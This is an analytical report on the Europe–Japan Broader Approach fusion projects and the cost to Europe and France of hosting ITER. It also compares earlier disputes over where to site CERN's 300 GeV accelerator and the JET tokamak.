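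| Project | Site | First term | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFMIF/EVEDA | Rokkasho, Aomori | 6 years | Design a materials-irradiation facility (IFMIF) and build a prototype of part of its accelerator |
| International Fusion Energy Research Centre (IFERC) | Rokkasho, Aomori | 10 years | Coordinate DEMO design, run a supercomputer and prepare for taking part in ITER experiments remotely |
| Satellite Tokamak Programme (JT-60SA) | Naka, Ibaraki | 10 years | Rebuild an existing Japanese tokamak with superconducting magnets and run experiments on it |

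Rokkasho, the losing site, received two of the three projects. It did not get the full materials facility, although in 2004 both bidders had offered to pay half the cost of one. The full facility, IFMIF, needs two accelerators, a target and a test hall. The Agreement funds a complete design, scale models of the target and test hall, and the first sections of one accelerator. Europe kept ownership of the prototype accelerator's injector, power supplies and control system, and must ship them home once the partners dismantle the prototype. Most other European components become the property of Japan's agency when it accepts them on site.

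A steering committee with equal numbers from each side directs the work and decides by consensus. Each project also has its own committee with the same balance and the same rule, so either side can block a plan, a budget or an appointment. If the two sides disagree about what the treaty means, they can resolve it only through discussion with each other.

Most contributions are in kind. For each one, Europe's agency and Japan's sign an arrangement that sets the specification, the schedule, the acceptance tests and the credit the supplier will receive. The credit need not match what the supplier spends. If a magnet with a credit of €10 million costs an Italian laboratory €13 million to make, the accounts still show €10 million. The partners can reallocate tasks within a project but must keep its total cost and the balance between them the same.

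Japan hosts these projects, which are smaller than ITER, and the Commission's memorandum on the treaty calls it "the Host Party". Its agency provides the working sites, gets the permits and moves European equipment from the port. Japan also exempts that equipment from customs duties and the European staff from income tax.

For the first ten years, neither Europe nor Japan could withdraw from the Broader Approach agreement on its own unless the ITER treaty ended or one of them left ITER. After that, either could withdraw with six months' notice. Japan therefore had a reason to stay in ITER, because Europe could have stopped its deliveries if Japan had left. Europe also paid gradually during ITER's construction, so Japan could not collect everything at the start and then lose interest in the reactor.

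### What Europe and Japan built

JT-60SA is the largest result. It is about 12 metres across, roughly half the size of ITER, according to World Nuclear News' *Euratom signs fusion energy declaration with Japan*, and is the existing machine closest to ITER in design. The treaty allowed ten years for it, including three for commissioning and operation, which implied construction would end around mid-2014.

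Workers finished assembling JT-60SA in March 2020. Repairs to a superconducting coil followed, and then a new round of tests (Hamada, 2024, *Integrated Commissioning Test of JT-60SA Magnet and Cryogenic Systems*). The restart began on 30 May 2023, when engineers started pumping the air out, according to the project's news page (JT-60SA, 2023, *Ready to cool down*). They then cooled the magnets to about −268°C. The machine produced its first plasma, at low power, late in 2023, around nine years after construction was originally due to end.

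The team soon switched it off again for about two years of upgrades. Technicians added 18 coils to correct errors in the magnetic field, according to Fusion for Energy's *Europe and Japan upgrade JT-60SA with new components*. They also wound two ring-shaped coils, each 8 metres across, inside the vessel and installed a new inner wall, more heating and more instruments. The United States has taken a small role in the project. QST (2025), the Japanese research institute that runs the machine, announced that Princeton's plasma physics laboratory would operate an instrument to study how impurities move through the plasma.

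In May 2026 the American Nuclear Society's *JT-60SA upgraded and ready for restart* reported that heating experiments would begin at the end of the year and last about six months. By late November the date had slipped slightly, and Fusion for Energy announced that vacuum pumping would be followed by magnet cooling and plasma operations "from next year", meaning 2027. OKDIARIO's *The world’s largest operating tokamak, JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning* reports more than 150 research proposals for the machine. But almost twenty years after the treaty took effect, JT-60SA has yet to start the high-power experiments it was built for.

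This delay did less harm than it might have, because ITER was also late. In 2020 the partners still expected ITER's first plasma in 2025. ITER now plans to begin research operation in 2034 and to use its full deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*. If JT-60SA resumes in 2027, physicists will have about seven years to use this smaller machine to test ways of running ITER.

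The prototype accelerator at Rokkasho, known as LIPAc, has taken even longer relative to its schedule. Its first six-year term would have ended in 2013, but in 2020 Fusion for Energy was still looking forward to it becoming operational. Engineers were still commissioning it in December 2024, when Fusion for Energy's *F4E and EUROfusion reinforce collaboration* listed the work among the agency's current projects. The research centre at Rokkasho had an easier task because governments can buy a supercomputer. The partners installed and ran one there, and used the centre for joint work on DEMO designs.

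The total cost is uncertain. The €339 million is the agreed value of Europe's contribution to the first phase, at 2005 exchange rates. It doesn't measure what the laboratories spent, and it excludes whatever Europe has contributed since 2020.

On 2 March 2020 the two sides signed a declaration that began a second phase, devoted to using the facilities. The first phase had run for ten years plus a three-year extension. The second was to last five years and could then be extended one year at a time. According to Fusion for Energy's *Europe and Japan prolong collaboration in fusion research* (2020), the partners would now set objectives and contributions annually, and Europe could contribute staff or equipment as these became available. Japan, as the host, would be expected to contribute more than Europe.

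### A payment, or research Europe needed anyway?

The Broader Approach can be seen as Europe's payment to Japan for giving up the reactor. The order of events supports this view. The negotiators fixed the sum in May 2005 and left the choice of projects for later, whereas a research agency would normally decide what it needed before asking what it would cost. They also required the projects to be in Japan, whether or not that was the best place for them. The Commission's memorandum calls the understanding with Japan, including these contributions, "instrumental" in the choice of Cadarache.

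On the other view, Europe bought research it would have wanted anyway. Scientists from all six parties had drawn up the list of projects more than a year before the deal, when nobody knew who would host ITER. European laboratories have also built the work into their plans. EUROfusion, the consortium that coordinates them, includes all three Broader Approach projects in its cooperation agreement with Fusion for Energy. And Europe is preparing to build DONES, a neutron source for testing fusion materials, in Spain, so it evidently wanted the materials research, though it would rather have the full facility at home.

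The end of the first ten years is a better test of whether the projects were useful to Europe. Europe had paid what it had promised and, from June 2017, could have left with six months' notice, but it stayed. This is decent evidence that they were useful, though JT-60SA was well advanced by then, and leaving would have meant giving up access to a machine Europe had already helped pay for. Europe also still needed Japan's factories and goodwill for ITER. Fusion for Energy's view that the partnership is a success counts for less because the agency runs Europe's half of it.

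Europe and Japan contributed equally to the facilities in Japan until the first phase ended in 2020. After that, Japan was expected to contribute more because it was the host. If hosts normally contribute more to such projects, the earlier equal split was itself a concession to Japan.

The terms of access to JT-60SA also suggest that Europe wanted more than research. Under the treaty, Japan's national programme and the joint programme each get half of the machine's running time. If Europeans use half of the joint time, they get a quarter of the total. Comparing that with Europe's share of the cost isn't entirely fair to Japan, which owned the original tokamak and was also paying for the rebuild through its national programme. But if Europe had cared only about the research, it would probably have bargained for more time or a smaller share of the cost.

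So the projects were useful to Europe, but it agreed to the amount and the location in order to get the ITER site. If Europe would have spent half of the €339 million on similar research anyway, the concession cost it about €170 million. That was small compared with the cost of the reactor, and both governments could defend it at home as spending on science.

### Which promises Europe kept

Europe kept its most valuable promise, which was to fund the three projects. Most of the hardware is in place, and the partnership has outlasted its original term by nine years. The promises on contracts and staff are harder to judge because the Joint Paper set no deadline for Japan to reach 20% and no penalty if it fell short. Japan could fill its share of the posts only if enough of its engineers were willing to move to southern France. The clause on the director-general did not specify how many appointments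 it covered, and by 2020 a Frenchman, Bernard Bigot, held the post.

Europe may never have to act on its promise on DEMO, because Euratom has to support Japan only if DEMO goes ahead "in the framework of an international co-operation". Physics Today left this condition out in 2005, when it reported that the EU would endorse a future Japanese bid. The condition is now the most important part of the clause, because Europe and Japan are planning separate machines. QST's announcement about the Princeton instrument refers to the partners' "respective DEMO programmes".

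Japan intends to build its own prototype power reactor. QST plans to start construction in the late 2020s and finish in 2038, according to The Japan News' *Nuclear Fusion Reactor Completion Targeted for 2038; Developer Aiming for 100,000-Kilowatt Generation* (2026). To save time, QST has reduced the design from 1.4 times ITER's size to the same size as ITER. It hopes that a year after completion the reactor will generate a net 10,000 kilowatts for several minutes, and later about 100,000 kilowatts in stable operation. The Japanese government has made fusion one of 17 strategic sectors and is planning for 3.1 trillion yen ($19.7 billion) of public and private investment by fiscal 2040, according to Cyprus Mail's *Japan’s fusion energy startup to begin power-on tests at pilot reactor* (2026).

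Europe has chosen a similar course. On 2 December 2026 the Commission published its first fusion strategy, which proposes two new test facilities, one for magnetic fusion and one for laser fusion. World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) says that interested member states would pay for, build and run them with industry, while the Commission would organise the choice of sites. The Commission aims to have both working by the early 2030s, before ITER begins its research. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) states the goal of making Europe the first to commercialise fusion, a goal that leaves little room for helping Japan to host a shared power plant.

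This makes the promise less valuable but doesn't break it, because the promise covers only a joint DEMO. If the chance of a joint DEMO is now one in twenty instead of one in four, the €25 million in the earlier calculation falls to €5 million.

Japan may not need Europe's support anyway, because a country that pays for its own reactor can build it where it likes. In 2025 the prefectural governments of Ibaraki, which already has JT-60SA, and Aomori, where Japan had wanted to build ITER, told the national government that they were interested in hosting the reactor.

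## What hosting ITER has cost Europe and France

The Moscow deal assigned 50% of ITER's construction cost to Euratom and 10% to each of the five other parties. India joined in December 2005, and a 10% share for India would have brought the total to 110%.

The negotiators kept the ratio of five to one and divided the cost into elevenths. Euratom took 5/11 (45.5%) and each of the six others 1/11 (9.1%), according to the 2006 memorandum in which the European Commission asked governments to approve the treaty. The negotiators turned the surplus from India's entry into a reserve. If the director-general asks for it and every member agrees, the members will contribute another tenth of the estimated cost, divided in the same way. Euratom would then pay exactly half of the original estimate and each other member a tenth, as they had promised before India joined. India's entry therefore saved the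 others money only if the project never needed the reserve.

The estimate dated from 2001. In 2008 prices it came to €5.9 billion, of which Euratom owed €2.7 billion, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). Each other member owed about €540 million.

Running costs follow a different split. Euratom pays 34%, Japan and the United States 13% each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia 10% each. The negotiators expected operation to cost about €310 million a year in 2008 prices, so Euratom's share would be €105 million a year, or €2.1 billion over the planned twenty years.

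### How large is the premium?

ITER's host premium varies greatly depending on whether it is measured against equal shares, national income or the share of running costs. The table shows all three measures, based on the original construction estimate in 2008 prices. The income figure is approximate and uses market exchange rates for 2005.

| Yardstick | Euratom's share as an ordinary member | Premium |
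|---|---|---|
| Equal shares among seven members | 14.3% | €1.84 billion |
| National income | About 39% | €0.38 billion |
| Share of running costs | 34% | €0.68 billion |
| Share actually paid by the losing bidder | 9.1% | €2.14 billion |

The largest figure is more than five times the smallest. The income-based figure also depends on how one measures income. Adjusting for local prices gives China and India more weight and cuts Europe's share to about a third, which nearly doubles the premium.

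ITER allows a fourth comparison, which few other projects do, because Europe and Japan fixed the terms before naming the host. If Rokkasho had won, Euratom would have owed the non-host's share of 10%, or 1/11 after India joined. That share is the best evidence of what Euratom would have paid without the site, and using it gives the highest premium, €2.14 billion.

The American share is also evidence against using income as the yardstick. The United States had about 35% of the seven members' combined income and agreed to pay 9.1% of construction. The partners did not charge non-hosts by the size of their economies, so there is little reason to think they would have charged Europe that way. Income still helps explain why European governments could accept the deal, because the host's 45.5% was not hugely out of proportion to Europe's share of the group's income, even though it was five times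 any other member's share of construction.

### France's part of the bill

Euratom gets only part of this money from the EU budget. The 2006 memorandum limited the EU budget's contribution to 40% of the construction cost, when Europe's share as host was still 50%. France, as host state, pays the remaining fifth of the European bill.

France directly pays a fifth of Europe's 5/11 share of construction, or 1/11 of the total. This is as much as the United States or China pays, although France has no vote of its own on the ITER Council.

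France also pays indirectly, as a contributor to the EU budget. If it supplies about 17% of that budget, its total on the original estimate was €900 million, made up of €536 million paid directly and €364 million through the EU budget. If Japan had won and the EU budget had covered all of Euratom's smaller share, France would have paid only about €90 million. Hosting therefore cost France roughly €810 million extra, or 38% of the extra cost to Europe. Taxpayers in the other EU countries paid the remaining 62%.

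That was a good bargain for France compared with hosting alone, and it helps explain why Spain wanted compensation for giving up its own site.

### Land, roads and dismantling

The formula leaves out several costs of hosting. An annex to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), requires the host to provide certain things at its own expense, including land; water, electricity and drainage up to the site boundary; and temporary offices. The power connection must carry pulses of up to 500 megawatts on top of a continuous supply of 120 megawatts, and the cooling supply must remove an average of 450 megawatts of heat.

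The host must also adapt the roads and bridges between the port of Marseille and the site to carry the largest components, and pay to transport them. It must set up an international school for the children of staff. The treaty assigns these duties to Euratom, which can appoint another body to carry them out. The negotiators expected it to appoint a French agency, Agence ITER-France. France planned to pass half of its contribution on to regional governments, so part of the premium falls on Provence.

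None of these items counts towards the 45.5%. A comparison based only on the formula will therefore understate what Europe and France pay.

Dismantling the reactor could be the most expensive addition. While it operates, the members will pay into a fund for dismantling, in the same proportions as they pay its running costs. The negotiators estimated the cost at €530 million in 2001 prices, of which Euratom would contribute €180 million. After the experiments end, the ITER Organization has up to five years to make the plant safe. It then gives the fund and the reactor to France and has no further responsibility for them, unless it and France have agreed otherwise.

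If dismantling costs twice as much as the fund contains, France will have to pay the remaining €530 million, almost as much as its direct share of the original construction estimate. The cost of dismantling a radioactive plant is hard to estimate decades in advance. The members can revise the estimate while ITER is running, which gives France some protection, but only if it notices the shortfall before the handover.

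If the members cancelled ITER before the fuel had made it radioactive, they would share the cost of dismantling it according to the construction formula, and Euratom, as host, would pay 45.5% instead of 34%.

### From €2.7 billion to more than €10 billion

The Council of the European Union set out the first long-term budget for Fusion for Energy in its *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking* (2007). It estimated that the agency would need €9.65 billion between 2007 and 2041, including €7.65 billion from Euratom. That covered running costs, the Broader Approach and preparations for a demonstration reactor, as well as ITER's construction.

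Soon afterwards it became clear that the 2001 construction estimate was far too low. In 2010 the ITER Council adopted a new one, and EU governments capped Fusion for Energy's spending at €6.6 billion up to 2020, in 2008 prices. The cap also covered the agency's salaries and its other projects, so comparing it with the original €2.7 billion exaggerates the increase. Based on the annex to the European Commission's 2017 paper, about €5.9 billion of the cap was intended for ITER's construction, a little over twice the original figure.

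Almost all of the increase was in the components and buildings that Europe had to supply. Their cost rose from €1.7 billion to €4.9 billion, while Europe's cash payments to the ITER Organization stayed at about €1 billion.

Costs kept rising, and by December 2015 Fusion for Energy had estimated the overruns on its in-kind contributions at more than €2 billion. A year later the ITER Council approved a new schedule, with first plasma in 2025 and operation with full fuel in 2035. Fusion for Energy would need about €7 billion more for 2021 to 2035, again in 2008 prices, including about €4.8 billion to finish construction. Most of the rest was for running the machine. Adding the €4.8 billion to the earlier €5.9 billion brings Europe's construction bill to between €10 billion and €11 billion, about four times what it had accepted in 2006.

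| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | €2.7 billion | Europe's share of construction, on the 2001 estimate |
| 2010 | €6.6 billion | Cap on all of Fusion for Energy's work up to 2020 |
| 2017 | About €7 billion more | All of the agency's work from 2021 to 2035 |
| Around the end of 2020 | €5.61 billion | Euratom's contribution for 2021 to 2027, in current prices |

The last figure comes from PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fusion energy*, which reports the agreement that member governments' ambassadors reached on the EU budget. The figure excludes France's payments as host state and allows for inflation, so it isn't directly comparable with those above.

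ITER also fell behind the 2016 schedule. In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed the current one and estimated the additional cost at about €5 billion. If the members share all of that by the construction formula, Euratom would pay €2.3 billion and each other member about €450 million. France's fifth of Euratom's share would also be about €450 million.

The EU's current budget ends in 2027, so governments must decide again how much to give ITER from 2028, at least six years before its research begins. Under the Commission's new fusion strategy, the Commission and Fusion for Energy will keep contributing to ITER, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește terenul pentru accelerarea dezvoltării energiei prin fuziune*. The Commission is also putting €77 million into a partnership with industry, which will match that sum. Bonini's *Il futuro energetico dell'UE passa per la fusione*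 (2026) ran under a headline that the EU has a strategy but not the money.

ITER may be part of the reason, because a host that cannot leave a project has to pay for it before paying for anything newer. The €5.61 billion for ITER from 2021 to 2027 averages €800 million a year. According to Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : l'Europe à fond sur la fusion*, the EU's nuclear research programme has €222 million for fusion in 2026 and 2027 together. That is €111 million a year, about a seventh of the annual ITER money.

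### Why overruns land on the host

Because each member pays a percentage of the total, a larger contributor pays more of any increase. For every extra €1 billion in the ITER Organization's cash budget for construction, Euratom pays €455 million and each of the other members pays €91 million. If every member's construction cost had risen fourfold, as Europe's did, the premium Euratom pays over the losing bidder would have grown from €2.1 billion to about €8.5 billion.

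Most of ITER's construction budget is for components and buildings, though, and members don't share overruns on these under the formula. As in the Broader Approach, each member promised to deliver certain items for a fixed credit, whatever they ended up costing. If a member's agency cannot deliver an item, the member has to give the ITER Organization enough money to buy it, plus the cost of administering the purchase.

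Euratom's list included all the concrete and steel-framed buildings. The negotiators valued them at 392,000 units, or about €650 million in 2008 prices, nearly a quarter of Euratom's contribution. If the buildings end up costing €1.3 billion, Euratom pays the extra €650 million alone and gets no more credit for it. If the members had bought the buildings from a shared budget, Euratom would pay €295 million of the increase and the others €59 million each.

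Buildings are particularly risky to promise because they have to fit everyone else's equipment. If a partner's component becomes heavier or needs another pipe, a wall or floor may have to change too. The European Commission describes continuous changes of this kind to the building complex around the tokamak, and further changes to meet stricter safety requirements after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

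As host, Euratom must also pay the extra cost if French authorities significantly change their safety regulations after the first licence application and this makes construction materially more expensive. The exception is a change that follows from international standards. Fukushima prompted reviews in many countries, so the partners could have argued about whether the new French requirements followed from such standards. The answer made little difference for the buildings, since Euratom was paying for them anyway.

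The ITER Organization had too little reason to avoid design changes while the members' agencies were paying for them. In 2015 the ITER Council created a Reserve Fund to compensate the agencies for changes that the organisation ordered. Members pay into the fund according to their construction shares, so Euratom now covers about 45% of the cost of such a change, whichever member's component it affects. Previously, Euratom paid the full cost of changes to its own components.

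Money from the fund came late for Europe. Fusion for Energy expected to recover about €110 million from it up to 2020 and another €90 million by 2025, but overruns had already passed €2 billion.

The other members also receive fixed credits for the components they make, so they too have to absorb overruns. Hosting does not explain all of Europe's increase. The Commission attributes much of it to an immature design and poor management at the ITER Organization. The Commission has an interest in blaming an organisation it doesn't run, but it also criticizes Fusion for Energy, which lacked industrial experience and had five directors in nine years. EU auditors found the agency's accounts reliable every year but warned that costs could rise further, and in 2016 the European Parliament delayed its approval of the 2014 accounts by six months.

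### What European firms got back

Between January 2008 and December 2015, Fusion for Energy awarded about €3.6 billion in Europe through some 750 contracts and 150 grants. The European Commission, which was then making the case for further funding, said that firms and laboratories in at least 20 EU countries had benefited.

Most of this sum is part of Europe's bill and should not be subtracted from it, because the agency was buying the components and buildings that Euratom had promised to deliver. Ordinary members also spend most of their contributions at home. As an ordinary member with a fifth of the commitment, Euratom might have placed about €0.7 billion of orders over the same period, so hosting accounts for roughly €2.9 billion of the €3.6 billion.

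At the 5% to 10% profit margins used in the estimate for Japan, European suppliers gained between €145 million and €290 million from the extra orders. That is well below the smallest of the four premiums. The true gain was probably higher than these profits, because many suppliers had spare workers and machines for much of this period. Construction in southern Europe collapsed after 2008, and a job at Cadarache was worth more to a builder who had no other work. But the gain would have to be several times higher to match the premium of €2.1 billion, and higher still to match the later one.

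French firms should do better than most as the work moves from factories to the site. The ITER Organization expected assembly and commissioning to take about seven years, and it hires the contractors directly. CERN's experience suggests that firms based nearby will win a large share of these on-site services.

The host gets no special rights to the technology. Members and the ITER Organization must license the inventions they make for ITER to one another on equal terms, free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. They can charge for commercial fusion use, but they cannot offer a fellow member worse terms than they give anyone else. Japanese and Korean companies can therefore use what European firms learn, except for know-how that is never patented or written down. That know-how may be the most valuable thing a supplier gets.

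### Votes, vetoes and the nuclear regulator

Euratom pays nearly half of the cost but does not control the project. During construction it has three of the nine votes on the ITER Council, and the other six members have one each. A proposal needs six votes to pass, so Euratom needs the support of three other members to pass a proposal and one to block it. The other six can pass a proposal without Euratom if they all agree.

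Euratom's position will be slightly weaker once ITER is running. It will then have six of 20 votes, Japan and the United States three each, and the other four members two each. A decision will need 11 votes from at least four members, so Euratom will need two allies to block it.

ITER's members must agree unanimously on the largest questions, including the total budget, changes to the cost shares and the choice of director-general. Euratom can therefore veto a larger budget, but doing so would stop work on a reactor in its own territory. It also can't reduce its 45.5% share of the cost unless every member that would have to pay more agrees.

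Euratom also cannot threaten to leave, because under the treaty the host may never withdraw. Any other member has been free to give notice since October 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect. Members that leave still owe their contributions to construction, which makes leaving less attractive.

The host has a special say over safety. The ITER Organization's legal immunities do not exempt it from French rules on nuclear safety, radiation, health or the environment. Euratom must agree to any council decision on complying with these rules.

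France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, does not submit its decisions to the council, and none of the seven members can overrule it. In January 2022 ASN halted assembly of the tokamak by refusing to lift a *hold point*, a stage that builders may not pass without its permission. Workers were about to weld together the sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma. ASN had doubts about the radiation shielding, the load on the foundations and the fit of the first sections.

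ASN's ability to delay work shouldn't be counted as bargaining power for France, because ASN is independent of the French government and Euratom pays the largest share of the ITER Organization's costs during a delay. The clause that charges Euratom for changes in French regulations probably didn't apply, since ASN was enforcing existing rules. The other partners therefore had to help pay for a delay that only a French authority could end. They had accepted that risk when they agreed to build in France, and they would have faced a Japanese regulator at Rokkasho.

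The host cannot choose its partners either, because the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. Removing Russia would also have been difficult in practice. Under the 2006 division of work, it supplies all of the switches and discharge circuits for the magnets' power supply and one of the six large ring-shaped magnets, which another member would have had to learn to make.

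## Two earlier European deadlocks: CERN's 300 GeV accelerator and the JET fusion machine

European governments had two long disputes over where to build shared machines before they competed with Japan to host ITER. CERN's members argued for much of the 1960s about the site of a new particle accelerator, and the European Community took almost two years to choose a site for JET, the tokamak that preceded ITER. Both machines were built beside an existing laboratory, as ITER later was at Cadarache. Using an existing laboratory settled the CERN dispute because only one site had the equipment that made the new machine cheap, but it did much less to settle the dispute over JET because several countries had a suitable laboratory.

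### A second laboratory for CERN

In the early 1960s European physicists wanted a 300 GeV (billion electronvolt) proton accelerator, with about ten times the energy of CERN's machine in Geneva. Almost everyone assumed it would need a new laboratory elsewhere. The engineers planned to build a ring 2.4 km across on the surface, but the land around CERN was narrow, populated and divided by the Franco-Swiss border. Pestre's preliminary study for a history of CERN, *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s, to construct a 3-400GeV proton synchrotron* (1992), also finds political reasons. Members thought it unwise to concentrate everything in Geneva and felt that another region should get the expected economic benefits.

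Nine member states offered 22 sites between them. Britain put forward Mundford, in Norfolk, "without commitment", according to Hansard (1965), the record of the British Parliament. CERN then asked each country to choose one site, but Italy kept two.

CERN tried to rank its candidate sites, whereas ITER's partners later compared theirs without agreeing how much each factor should count. In 1967 three senior CERN council members, from countries that had offered no site, began giving each site a numerical score on every factor. They proposed to score flatness by the volume of rock that builders would have to dig out. They grouped the scores under three headings: building the laboratory, running it, and persuading people to live there. The French and Italian sites did best, but each got top marks under only two headings. The Greek site came last under all three.

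The council noted the report without discussing it. Every government except the French, whose site had come out best overall, then sent in criticisms. Belgium objected that adding up values for rock, climate and housing was bound to be partly subjective, and Austria rejected the conclusions outright. So a scoring system might not have saved the ITER partners much trouble, although the CERN panel devised its method only after the bids had arrived, when each government could see how the method rated its own site.

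In June 1968 Britain refused to join the 300 GeV project. It paid about a quarter of CERN's budget, so the other countries had to shrink the plan, and by 1969 they had cut the cost from 1,776 million Swiss francs to 1,335 million. Pestre attributes the refusal to Britain's financial troubles and to the French veto on its entry into the Common Market. The site also played a part. Hansard's *300 GeV nuclear accelerator* records that the minister Shirley Williams told MPs that the physicists advising the government had assumed the machine would be in Britain, and that there were strong indications it would not be.

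By December 1969 six countries had agreed to take part, and all except Switzerland were offering a site. CERN's *Archives of Cornelius Jacobus Zilverschoon (1923-2012)* lists the five candidates: Göpfritz in Austria, Focant in Belgium, Le Luc in France, Drensteinfurt in Germany and Doberdo in Italy. Germany announced that its cabinet would reconsider the matter if the others did not choose Drensteinfurt. The Swiss government invited ministers from the six countries to a meeting at the end of January 1970 to settle the question, but called it off after Germany asked for a postponement a few days beforehand.

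Pestre thinks Germany had realised that Drensteinfurt would lose, although the relevant archives were still closed when he wrote. He also repeats a claim from an earlier book that France had promised to support the Belgian site if Belgium bought French Mirage fighters.

### The design that ended the contest

John Adams, the British engineer who had built CERN's existing accelerator, was now director of the 300 GeV project. Four weeks after the ministers' meeting collapsed, he suggested building the new machine next to the old one.

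Adams's first proposal relied on a "missing magnet" design. Such an accelerator uses magnets to bend protons around a ring, and with more magnets it can hold protons of higher energy. Adams would leave half of the magnet positions empty at first. The machine would start at 150 GeV, and engineers could later double its energy by filling the gaps with ordinary magnets, or raise it further with superconducting ones. He also reduced the ring's diameter from 2.9 km to 1.5 km. In the version he sent to council members in March, the diameter was 1.8 km, still small enough for the land beside CERN.

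Over the next few weeks Adams and his colleagues made two more changes. They moved the ring into a tunnel about 30 metres down, so it could pass under farmland and needed only a few buildings on the surface. They also decided to use CERN's existing accelerator as the *injector*, the machine that speeds up the protons before they enter the main ring. This alone saved about 200 million francs.

The injector was the main factor in the choice of site. Engineers could have built a smaller ring with missing magnets at Drensteinfurt or Le Luc, but only Geneva had a working proton accelerator to feed it, along with workshops, offices and an experimental hall. Adams argued in his 1971 account, *The European 300 GeV Programme*, that the large saving was possible only beside the existing laboratory, so the members no longer had a choice of site.

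Adams's March 1970 version needed 750 million francs of new money, against 1,431 million for the earlier plan in 1969 prices. Physicists objected that 150 GeV was too little, because a rival American machine was due to reach 400 GeV in 1972. The tunnel let the engineers widen the ring to 2.2 km, enough for 400 GeV with ordinary magnets. Adams says the new approach could halve the original cost, while Europhysics News (1970) says the proposal before the council needed two-thirds of the money required at a separate site. The bigger ring may explain some of the difference between these estimates.

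In 1966, physicists considered using the old accelerator as an injector but rejected the idea because they thought it would disrupt existing experiments and save little. Colin Ramm, who ran one of CERN's divisions, had argued for a Geneva site since 1961 but found few allies. Some of the engineering was new in 1970, but the members' failure to agree on another site probably did more to change minds.

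The Geneva proposal also made it easier for bidders to give up their claims. Germany gave up Drensteinfurt, but no rival candidate won. France had to give up Le Luc but still did well, since the new laboratory stood on its side of the border. Italy, Belgium and France regretted that the council had dropped the earlier plan without discussing it, but all three joined the new one.

Britain joined too. In December 1970 the education secretary, Margaret Thatcher, announced that the government could pay for it without additional public spending, according to Hansard (1970). The cost, the site and the party in power had all changed since Britain refused in 1968, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

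On 19 February 1971 the council approved the machine, with ten of the twelve members taking part. It reached 400 GeV in June 1976. If the ministers had agreed on a site in January 1970, their eight-year programme would have run until about 1978, so physicists may have got their machine sooner because the meeting collapsed.

### Asking the hosts to pay more

Adams expected that keeping everything on one site would also make later machines cheaper. CERN has built its big accelerators at Geneva ever since, and the 300 GeV machine became the injector for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). But this also means France and Switzerland don't have to outbid anyone, so the other members can pressure them only by withholding approval or money.

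In 1994, Germany and Britain wanted CERN's two hosts, France and Switzerland, to pay 10% of the LHC's projected cost of $2.02 billion on top of their normal contributions, according to Down To Earth's *Breaks in particle accelerator* (1994). Hansard (1994) records that the British government justified the demand by the "considerable benefits" the hosts got from having CERN at Geneva. Seventeen of CERN's 19 members had already voted for the LHC, but the council kept its session open until Germany and Britain were ready to agree.

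The council approved the collider unanimously on 16 December. France and Switzerland promised extra contributions of about 200 million Swiss francs, according to Europhysics News (1995). At the exchange rates of the time, that was roughly three-quarters of what Germany and Britain had asked for, or 7% to 8% of the projected cost. CERN described the contributions as voluntary, although Germany and Britain had made them a condition of approval.

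Germany also kept a discount that held its share of the budget at 22.5% until the end of 1998. Budget recommendations would now need support from a majority of members that together contributed at least 70% of the budget. Germany could therefore block a recommendation with the help of members paying a little over 7.5%.

The premium for hosting is easier to see at CERN than at ITER because CERN's members already paid regular shares, so anything the hosts paid beyond theirs was the premium. That amount doesn't show what the site was worth to France and Switzerland, which might have paid more if another country could have offered a tunnel.

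The same question could arise over the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a proposed 91 km ring under France and Switzerland. On 22 May 2026 the council adopted the collider's first stage as CERN's next flagship project, but it has not approved construction. CERN (2026) estimates the cost at 15 billion Swiss francs over about 12 years and expects most of it to come from the regular budget. Guimarães da Costa (2026), in *Impressions from the FCC Week*, reports that CERN needs 4 to 5 billion from elsewhere. Private donors have pledged €860 million, and the EU's draft budget for 2028 to 2034 includes €3 billion for the project.

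If the EU provides all the money requested, it and the donors would together supply about 3.6 billion francs, leaving between 0.4 and 1.4 billion to find. CERN's request for EU funding mentions countries outside Europe and private donors as other possible contributors, but no supplement from the hosts. If France and Switzerland paid the same proportion as they did for the LHC, they would add a little over 1.1 billion francs, which would cover most or all of the gap.

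Germany said in 2024 that it could not afford its expected contribution of €4 billion to €5 billion to CERN's proposed collider, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation, other member states*. In its project file, CERN forecasts that the collider would bring the two host states 520 million francs of spending a year while it runs, as Lyon Capitale's *Projet FCC* reports.

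The hosts can answer that they would also bear most of the disruption. The ring needs eight surface sites covering about 40 hectares, and eighty local politicians from both countries have complained about the lorries and excavated rock, according to Lyon Capitale's *Haute Savoie*.

France and Switzerland finished their public consultations at the start of October 2026. Later that month, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN still faced difficult funding negotiations. CERN's council plans to discuss financial models in Tallinn in February 2027 and aims to make a final decision in 2028, although a project schedule presented in June puts that decision in the second quarter of 2029.

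### Culham against Garching

JET's designers began work at Culham, in Oxfordshire, in 1973 and completed their main design in 1975. Several governments wanted the machine. Europhysics News' *Waiting for JET* (1977) lists Cadarache, Culham and Garching, near Munich, among the sites discussed at various times. Italy insisted on Ispra, where the European Commission already had a research centre. The Commission also proposed Ispra, but Britain, France and Germany objected.

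The Euratom treaty required ministers to approve research programmes unanimously, and JET was part of one, so any government could hold up the machine while it pressed for its own site. On 24 February 1976 the research ministers failed to agree, but they released that year's money for the rest of the fusion programme, according to Hansard (1976). In November they released the remaining funds for the five-year programme, again without JET. Releasing the money protected the national laboratories from the dispute, but it may also have prolonged the dispute, because a government could go on blocking JET without putting its own researchers out of work.

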